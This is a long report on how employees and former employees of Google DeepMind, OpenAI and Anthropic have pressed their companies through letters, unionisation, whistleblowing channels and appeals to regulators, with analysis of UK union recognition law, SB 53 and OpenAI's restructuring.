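Google signed a deal that let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A company spokeswoman said at the time that Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the contract lacked safeguards against both. He resigned after months of urging stronger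 restrictions, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

The 2026 letter was weaker than the Maven letter in at least two ways. It had less than a sixth as many signatures, even though Google had more than doubled in size. Refusing had also become more expensive, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all made similar agreements with the Pentagon, and Google would have been giving business to its rivals. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

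Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had also reduced their bargaining power. This is probably truer of Google as a whole than of DeepMind, whose researchers are scarce. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), which relies largely on employees who support the union, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving.

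### From a letter to a union

Within days of the Pentagon deal, DeepMind employees in London tried a more formal approach. Two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, wrote to Google in early May asking it to recognise them, which means accepting them as the staff's representatives in negotiations. The employees wanted four things, which Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) lists:

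- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries
- the return of the commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

One DeepMind researcher hoped for more, telling Nolan that a union might win staff a place in ethics reviews or decisions about releasing models, "or even on the Alphabet board". The walkout organisers had also demanded a board seat, but recognition in Britain gives a union no right to one at an American parent company.

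Of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted, 98 per cent backed the request for recognition. The union has not published how many members it had there. The staff as a whole had not voted, although many headlines that month gave the impression that they had voted to unionise. The result shows support only among union members, who could be expected to want a union.

On 19 May Google rejected the request but offered to hold talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left the talks to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to staff who did not. Bot Mutiny's *Google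 DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) relays both statements from WIRED.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

### How a British union wins recognition

The procedure has six main steps.

1. The union asks the employer for recognition in writing. The employer has 10 working days to accept, refuse or offer to negotiate.
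2. If the employer offers to negotiate, the two sides have 20 working days to reach a deal, or longer if both agree, as Muvija M (2026) explains in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*.
3. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the committee. At least 10 per cent of the workers it wants to represent must already be members, according to Penningtons' *Trade union law changes from April 2026*.
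4. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of workers whom the union would represent. If they cannot, the committee decides.
5. The workers in the unit vote, if the committee orders a ballot. The union needs a simple majority of the votes cast.
6. If the union wins, the employer must negotiate with it over pay, hours and holidays. The law does not oblige either side to agree to anything.

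Parliament made this easier in 2026. Until 6 April, a union had to show at the third step that most of the workers were likely to support it, usually with a petition. It also needed yes votes from at least 40 per cent of the whole unit, as well as a majority of those who voted. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a government notice, announced the end of both rules. In a unit of 1,000 people where 500 vote, 251 yes votes are now enough, compared with 400 under the old rule.

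Once the committee has received an application, an employer can no longer dilute the union's support by hiring, because people who join afterwards cannot vote and do not count towards the size of the unit, according to Thompsons' *Trade union rights*. Anyone who started at DeepMind after mid-November 2026 will therefore be unable to vote in the ballot, even though the result would cover their job.

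Who is in the bargaining unit can matter as much as the campaign, since a union that is popular with researchers might lose the ballot if the unit also included managers or sales staff. A dispute over the unit may be a bigger obstacle than getting an application accepted, because the committee let most applications proceed in the year to March 2026, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report*.

### Who would vote, and when

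Reports differ on how many DeepMind staff are involved. Bot Mutiny gives about 1,000, all in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn describes a London office of 1,200 people for whom the union would negotiate. The most likely explanation is that 1,200 is roughly the whole office and 1,000 is the group in the application, which leaves out some kinds of job. Hiring between May and December could also explain part of the gap. Neither number is final until the two sides agree on a bargaining unit or the committee sets one.

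The campaign would be much the same whether the unit had 1,000 or 1,200 employees. The unions would need 100 members in the smaller unit or 120 in the larger to pass the 10 per cent test. Organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. If exactly half voted, the unions would need 251 or 301 yes votes for a majority.

At the beginning of December 2026 the vote had not taken place, and staff expected it in the coming months. The committee can decide whether to accept an application in about four weeks, as it did for a union of some security and reception staff in London, which applied on 23 July 2026 and got its *Acceptance Decision* on 21 August. At that speed, the DeepMind unions would get a decision in the second week of December.

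Later steps can take much longer. The CWU branch that organises technology workers is also trying to represent the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Talks stalled over managers, and Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) explains that the committee had to schedule a hearing on who belonged in the unit. The CWU's application for an Apple shop in Cambridge lasted from May 2025 to June 2026 and ended with a *Recognition Decision* that the union was not entitled to recognition. A process that long would give Google time to sign many more military contracts.

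### What Google would have to negotiate

DeepMind's staff mostly want to bargain over what their work is used for, but the law gives them a right to bargain over other matters. According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that staff can negotiate over holidays, pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

This correctly describes what a union can compel. The government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* describes the right as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holidays". CWU and Unite know this. They had already campaigned for recognition across Google's British workforce after the 2023 layoffs, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* mentions only those three subjects.

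But the law sets only a minimum. An employer can agree to negotiate over anything, and some unions hope for more than the law requires. Prospect, another union, won access to Google's British offices in November 2026 under a new legal right to recruit at work. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect wants a say over how Google introduces AI into its employees' jobs. DeepMind's staff could offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for an ethics body, but Google could refuse to discuss the offer, and the committee could not force it to.

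Recognition also gives a union some rights to information. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), an employer must inform a recognised union, and sometimes consult it, about large redundancies, transfers of staff to another company and, if the union asks, training and health and safety. The employer must also disclose information the union needs for bargaining, and the committee can order it to do so. These rights would help employees whose jobs were at risk from automation. They would probably not entitle anyone to the results of a model's safety tests, because "health and safety" here means the safety of people at work, not of everyone the model might affect.

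The right to refuse work is the closest of the four demands to ordinary bargaining. It concerns an employee's own duties, which unions have always cared about, whereas a demand that Google drop a customer concerns the company's business. The difference could also matter in a strike, because British law protects strikers only in disputes mainly about employment.

A right to refuse might do less for oversight than its supporters hope. If a few engineers decline to work on a military project, managers can usually replace them, and the people most likely to notice a problem with the project would no longer be working on it. In Hirschman's terms, refusal would be a small-scale exit that reduces voice. The right would work better if so many scarce specialists refused that the project had to stop, or if managers had to report refusals to someone outside the project.

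The ethics body could do more, depending on its design. The employees' demand for independence doesn't specify who would appoint its members, what they could read or whether they could block a contract. A body like the 2019 council would satisfy the demand but change very little. DeepMind's staff may also need outside review more than before. Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, raising fears that the team will lose access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

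The campaign is mostly about how governments use AI, not whether the models are safe. An overseer with power over military contracts might have no authority over the release of a model that failed its safety tests. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States worry more about the risk to humanity's survival, and thought this might be enough to start unions there. The DeepMind union would have to take up that risk separately.

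### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong ban on criticism

While the unions negotiated, the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, got a quicker response. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. During her maternity leave she became increasingly concerned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

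In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori says she tried to change things from inside. After returning to work in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She then shared news articles in internal channels, but Google deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. She also signed the April letter to Pichai and supported the union.

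She decided to leave because of the Pentagon deal. She stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human" and called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea".

Liguori took a legal risk by speaking publicly. Her contract contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred her for life from criticising her employer, even after she left. Other DeepMind employees in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar terms. Dozens joined an internal discussion, some comparing the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. One doubted that a court would enforce the clause but thought it was there "to basically intimidate people", according to *Google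 Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, whatever their contract says. But the protection has conditions, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) explains, and it does not cover all public criticism. A researcher who thought that a lawful military contract was unwise, or that a legal product was dangerous, might not qualify. That researcher would have to guess whether Google would sue, and could easily decide to say nothing.

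By early November, Google had removed the ban on criticism after employment from contracts for new hires, and an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against people who had left. Existing contracts stayed the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and employees wanted the clause removed from those as well. By 1 December, the company was considering amending them too, Steinhorn reports.

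The staff were right to hold out for new contracts. Later management could go back on a promise not to enforce a clause, just as Google changed its mind about weapons. Google also points out that staff can report safety concerns through internal channels. Those channels may work for a flaw that managers want to fix, but Liguori objected to a decision her managers had made on purpose, and she had already tried raising it internally.

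One resignation and the publicity around it led to a change of policy in about two weeks, while the unions had spent six months seeking recognition without success. Google gave up very little, since it kept the Pentagon contract and Project Nimbus, the two things that had made Liguori leave. But the change could still improve oversight, because former employees who can speak freely give regulators and journalists a source of information other than the company.

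### A union's standing against a letter's leverage

Letters work quickly. The campaign against the ethics council succeeded in nine days, and OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive in about two days. A letter can also make any demand, including one that employers don't have to discuss. But its force depends on attention and on the fear that signatories will leave, and both fade. Seven years after the Maven campaign, many of the signatories had presumably left Google, and the company could drop its principles without breaking an agreement.

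A recognised union can take up each new dispute without gathering signatures again. If the committee orders recognition, Google will have to keep negotiating with the union each year and normally cannot apply to end the arrangement for three years. If the Maven principles had been part of a collective agreement, Google would at least have had to tell the union before abandoning them. It might still have gone ahead, because British collective agreements are usually not enforceable in court unless they say so in writing.

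The ballot would also be better evidence than a letter of what employees think. Because votes are anonymous, employees can vote yes without fearing for their jobs, or no without fearing their colleagues' disapproval. OpenAI's employees had neither protection in 2023, when they could watch the list of signatures grow. DeepMind's organisers have kept their own names out of the press, partly to imitate a Serbian student movement that had no public leaders. British law also forbids employers to dismiss people for joining a union or taking part in its activities, which makes criticism through a union less risky than signing an open letter.

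These advantages make staff more independent of management, but a union is still not an independent overseer. Its officers answer to the members, many of whom own Alphabet stock and want their projects to succeed. If members cared more about pay than about military contracts, the union would have to follow them. That becomes more likely as the union grows beyond the people who joined in protest. The law also encourages a focus on pay, because it gives the union a right to bargain over pay but not over ethics.

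A no vote would also have a lasting effect, because the unions would generally have to wait three years before applying again for the same group of workers. The employees whose letter failed in April 2026 could have sent another immediately.

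## Letters from former employees: the right to warn and OpenAI's restructuring

Many of the best-informed critics of frontier AI developers are former employees. They cannot threaten to resign or strike, but they have less to lose than current staff, since no manager can dismiss them and they have already given up any unvested shares. That makes it easier for them to take a complaint to a court or regulator, which few current employees would dare to do.

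Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, however, and some of them join competitors. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company in a court filing in April 2025, was by then working at Anthropic. An employee of a rival has a reason to attack OpenAI, but Markov also had a financial reason to keep quiet. He told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if the suit he was supporting succeeded (*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025).

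### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI used shares like Markov's to discourage criticism. Departing employees received an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed these terms on 17 May, and Willison (2024) quoted her report the same day.

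Vested shares are supposed to belong to the employee, but OpenAI had in effect made them conditional again when someone left. According to Business Insider's summary of Vox's documents, the company had used such language since 2019 and gave some people seven days to decide. One employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual". The secrecy may have done as much harm as the threat, because a regulator who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they were satisfied or had signed away the right to complain.

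Sam Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* compares his apology with Vox's second report, published four days later. Vox had obtained the papers that created the company holding OpenAI's staff equity. Altman had signed them in April 2023, and they gave that company almost arbitrary power over the shares. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but nobody else at OpenAI had removed the language in five years.

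Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the agreement at a meeting on 22 May, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested shares whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses. NBC Los Angeles reports one exception, for people whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

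Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. A person usually needs some bargaining power to obtain a mutual clause, so the exception for mutual clauses may have kept some of OpenAI's most senior former employees quiet, who probably had the most to tell.

The company reversed a five-year-old practice within six days, without a mass letter or a threat to resign. Leaked documents were the main reason. The recent departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, also contributed, as did Leike's statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

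In July 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators and made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. This was a stronger legal claim than unfairness to departing staff, because SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency.

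### Thirteen signatures and four principles

The 2024 letter on the right to warn appeared on 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI withdrew the clause. Seven of its thirteen signatories gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory working at a frontier developer. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

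The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they publish, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and need tell governments very little. Employees can fill some of that gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Nor did the signatories think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to solve the problem. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* they asked companies to accept four principles:

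1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
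4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The second principle names three recipients for employees' concerns, and each could make up for a weakness in the others. A board can stop a release but may side with the chief executive. A regulator is outside the company but may have no power over a risk that no law covers. An independent organisation might understand the technical problem best but could only advise. It also matters that anonymity is verifiable, because employees who have only the company's word that a hotline is anonymous may not use it.

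Companies have the most reason to resist the fourth principle. In practice, the employee who wants to publish would be the one to judge whether the other processes have failed, and a mistaken employee could give away security details or help a competitor. The signatories tried to limit this danger by agreeing to use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed, and to avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. In effect, they offered companies fewer public disclosures in exchange for a good private channel.

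The letter contained little evidence of particular failures. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, but the lack of detail left outsiders unable to judge how serious the hidden problems were.

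### What the companies offer now

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its "track record" on safety. It had already met most of the first principle, and its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, had been running since April. OpenAI also tells employees they may report to several public bodies, including the SEC and California's attorney general.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing rules (OpenAI, 2024), which then dealt mainly with misconduct. The current version has separate sections on AI safety concerns and on reporting outside the company. This change is important because a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may not be accusing anyone of misconduct.

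In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports concerned insiders at AI companies, judged the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders a detailed critique of the old policy, so it was partly assessing the response to its own advice.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments. The anonymous channel is narrower than OpenAI's policy. AIWI points out that the channel's published rules do not cover other misconduct or breaches of law, which Anthropic handles under separate policies. But research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use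 it.

Reports in that channel go first to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff who distrust the officer can go to the board, but at one stage the director who handled such reports was Daniela Amodei, who is also part of senior management. The channel also depends on the company's commitments, which change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. If the company drops a commitment before acting against it, staff have no breach to report.

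In 2025 *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, listed Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, as having no public policy. DeepMind also kept a lifelong ban on criticism in its British contracts for more than two years after OpenAI had dropped its own.

None of the three companies appears to have accepted the fourth principle or given staff the independent expert organisation described in the second. Their own channels help information reach managers and sometimes directors, but are little use to someone like Sofia Liguori, whose managers already knew what she objected to.

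### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. This is consistent with the anonymity of OpenAI's signatories in 2024, but it is unclear how common the problem is, and there seems to be no representative survey of frontier developers' staff on reporting channels.

Such a survey would be hard to run. People who answer questions from a whistleblowing group probably distrust their employers more than their colleagues do, which would exaggerate the problem, but the most frightened employees might not answer, which would hide some of it. A company's own survey would reach more people, but they might doubt that their answers were anonymous. Readers would learn little from any percentage without knowing how many people the researchers invited, how they found them, and how many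 replied from each company.

*Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records AI companies' answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. OpenAI pointed to its public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had unpublished policies, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. These replies help compare what exists on paper, but they cannot show whether an engineer would feel safe using the policies.

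### What the law protects

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that whistleblower law covered illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. Lawmakers have since closed part of that gap. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both have provisions specifically for people who report problems at AI companies.

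SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

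The act defines such a risk narrowly, as the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of the routes the act lists, such as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

Suppose a tester at a large developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, and managers plan to release it anyway. The law protects the tester for reporting this to the attorney general, even if the release would be legal. Small changes to the example can remove that protection.

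| Change to the example | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| The tester tells a newspaper or an independent research group | No, because neither is a recipient the act names |
| A salesperson reports the same result | Probably not, because managing these risks is not their job |
| Managers cut testing from eight weeks to two, and the tester thinks this reckless but cannot identify a specific danger | Probably not, unless the cut breaks the company's published safety framework |
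| The tester thinks the company should not be racing to build more capable models at all | No |

The third row describes perhaps the most likely dispute at a frontier developer. When managers shorten testing, testers seldom know whether the model is dangerous, because they needed the extra weeks to find out. The law protects them less than it would if they had already discovered a specific danger.

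SB 53 also gives directors information they might not otherwise get. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This turns part of the 2024 letter's second principle into a legal duty. The reports still reach the board through the company, though, and nothing obliges the directors to act on them.

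Under federal law, AI employees who report problems have to rely on general whistleblower rules, such as the SEC's, which cover an AI problem only when it also falls within the relevant agency's field. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report certain dangers from AI as well as breaches of law. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

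The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including former workers, job applicants and contractors as well as current staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People may tell the press if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. They may do so immediately if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

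The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a careless release could be a breach. The directive does not cover reports about decisions that are lawful but unwise. It also does not cover most of DeepMind's researchers, because they work in London and Britain is no longer in the EU.

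### The campaign against OpenAI's plan

Some former employees had more success when they asked public officials to use their existing powers. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, had asked a federal court to block OpenAI's restructuring. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in March 2025 and called the request "extraordinary", but let other parts of the case continue, according to a New York Times article that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes. On 11 April, twelve former employees sought permission to file a "friend of the court" brief, which lets outsiders offer a judge information or arguments. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented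 them. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy, and four had also signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn.

The former employees mainly argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). In a personal declaration, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the exit agreements, and described OpenAI's charter as a smokescreen that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", and that its new structure would match Anthropic's, where some of the former employees now worked. This reply did not address their objection, which was about whether the nonprofit would keep control.

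In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) declined to accept the former employees' brief on 1 May because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She had earlier accepted briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode, an advocacy group. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* suggests that timing may explain the difference, since Encode wrote when the court was deciding whether to block the restructuring. By May the question was only whether Musk's claims could go forward, so the former employees' main contribution, their first-hand knowledge, was of little use.

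Later in April, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees by Fortune's count, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, copying the nonprofit's board. The campaign's published list of signatories includes ten former employees, along with Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several law professors. Five of the ten had also joined the court brief. Much of the pressure came from the same fairly small group, so the number of letters does not show how widely former staff shared their concerns.

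Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter, argued that under charity law OpenAI's nonprofit could not give up control just because it would receive valuable shares in return. OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, and building AGI was only one means to that end. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The signatories argued that no amount of money would buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

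They also thought the plan would leave nobody to defend the public, because the power to sue would pass from the attorneys general to stockholders, who would mostly want more profit.

OpenAI answered that it needed capital. Its competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and recruits, and some of its own investors had secured the right to get their money back if it failed to simplify its structure. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that its charitable mission had remained its "North Star" and that it had changed its structure to pursue that mission while competing with for-profit rivals. The argument has some force, because a charity that falls far behind cannot influence how others build AGI. But the campaigners pointed out that investors had objected to the cap on their profits, and that OpenAI had not explained why removing the cap also meant removing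 the nonprofit's control.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Lawfare describes Altman's letter explaining how the company's thinking had changed since 2015. OpenAI still planned to remove its profit caps. The attorneys general agreed not to object after five more months of negotiation, on terms that required safety decisions to be based only on the mission.

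### What the campaign asked for and what it got

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the restructuring as a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

| Request in April 2025 | Final terms in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The attorneys general can enforce the mission | They can enforce the nonprofit's remaining duties and 20 specific conditions |
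| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | No cap; the nonprofit gets 26 per cent of the stock and a right to more if the share price rises enough |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and help, a careful project that is close to AGI | The company adopts the charter containing the promise, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the company | A majority must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies |
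| The board gets information and resources | The nonprofit has access to research, models and employees, but no guaranteed budget |

The access to employees lets the nonprofit's directors question researchers directly, without waiting for managers to summarise a problem or for somebody to report it through a hotline. Part-time directors will need their own staff to make much use of this access, which is why the campaigners urged OpenAI to give the Safety and Security Committee full-time employees and outside experts.

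The nonprofit also shares some power over the company's board with other stockholders. It alone appoints directors, but the other stockholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. On the holdings of October 2025, with one vote per share, removing a director without the nonprofit's support would have taken about 67 per cent of all votes. The other stockholders held 74 per cent, so they could not have succeeded without Microsoft. Removing a cautious director would therefore have been difficult, but it could become easier if new share issues shrink the nonprofit's stake.

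The campaigners also worried about the nonprofit's right to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which they thought might tempt its directors to favour speed. A tenfold rise over that period requires growth of about 17 per cent a year, so delaying one model for three months would hardly affect the outcome unless the deadline were close. The shares the nonprofit already owns probably give its directors a stronger reason to favour speed.

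### Who changed OpenAI's mind

The attorneys general had the most direct power because OpenAI needed them not to object. The campaigners themselves wrote that the officials had required most of the improvements. Both offices were already examining the restructuring when the April letter arrived, so they might well have insisted on nonprofit control without it.

Litigation added to the pressure on OpenAI. Four days before the company's announcement, Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust to proceed. OpenAI then faced a trial over whether it had promised to remain a nonprofit, and abandoning nonprofit control before it would have looked bad to a jury. But OpenAI must have been discussing its decision for more than four days, so the ruling probably wasn't the only cause.

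Investors mostly pushed against what the former employees wanted. They got the profit caps removed but accepted a nonprofit that appoints the board, which suggests they cared more about returns than control. The compromise separated these two issues, which the April letter had accused OpenAI of conflating. This may be a coincidence, since any competent negotiator could have found the same solution.

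The former employees probably had more effect on the details than on the decision itself. They knew which promises had mattered inside OpenAI, including the charter. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office later called its adoption "one of the key concessions that we got". The charter was public and other groups were also lobbying, so even this concession cannot be credited to the former staff alone. But they were better placed to tell officials how the company had used the charter to recruit people like them.

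Their appeals to public officials also had a more lasting effect than Musk's lawsuit. In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected his case because he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The 20 conditions still bind the company, and the attorneys general can take it to court if it breaks them. Former employees cannot enforce the conditions themselves, but they can report suspected violations to the attorneys general.

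## Staff campaigns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and the dismissals

In 2026, current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic took over much of the public criticism that former employees had led. They risked more than former employees did, and in October three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs.

### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in an open letter that asked their own companies to rule out domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

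The letter did not stop OpenAI or Google from making agreements with the Pentagon that year. But the signatories had objected to only two uses, and an agreement that really excluded both would have given them what they wanted. Outsiders cannot see what the military does with a model on a classified network, so employees have to trust the contract and whoever enforces it. The companies also had a strong commercial reason not to copy Anthropic, which had lost the Pentagon's business.

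Anthropic's researchers had more influence, perhaps because their managers had already taken a stand. According to Curi, researchers complicated the company's later attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Curi thinks any deal a frontier developer makes now has to satisfy its top scientists too. That includes deals with rival companies. Such an informal veto could stop a reckless contract, but also an agreement between companies to slow down, if the researchers disliked the terms.

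### Pacing the Frontier

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition for tools to slow AI development, wrote to the US government instead of their employers. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 28 July 2026) reported a thousand signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. Other counts exceed 1,200. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatures, about a third, came from OpenAI employees. That would have been half of OpenAI's workforce in November 2023, but the company has grown a lot since.

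Taking this demand to a government makes sense because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, while a rule or monitoring system that covers every company removes much of that disadvantage. Employees, including senior executives, could therefore sign without asking their own company to sacrifice anything.

The petition is weak evidence of dissent because executives supported it. Some of those executives may have had mixed motives, since people close to the companies told Curi that firms expecting regulation try to make the rules as favourable as possible.

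The petition popularized the idea of "pacing". Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), had coined the term. The petition's effect on government policy is harder to trace, because that summer's safety incidents also gave officials reasons to worry.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Coxon left Anthropic in September, he publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. His departure gave them an occasion to speak, even though departures tend to weaken protest, as Hirschman observed.

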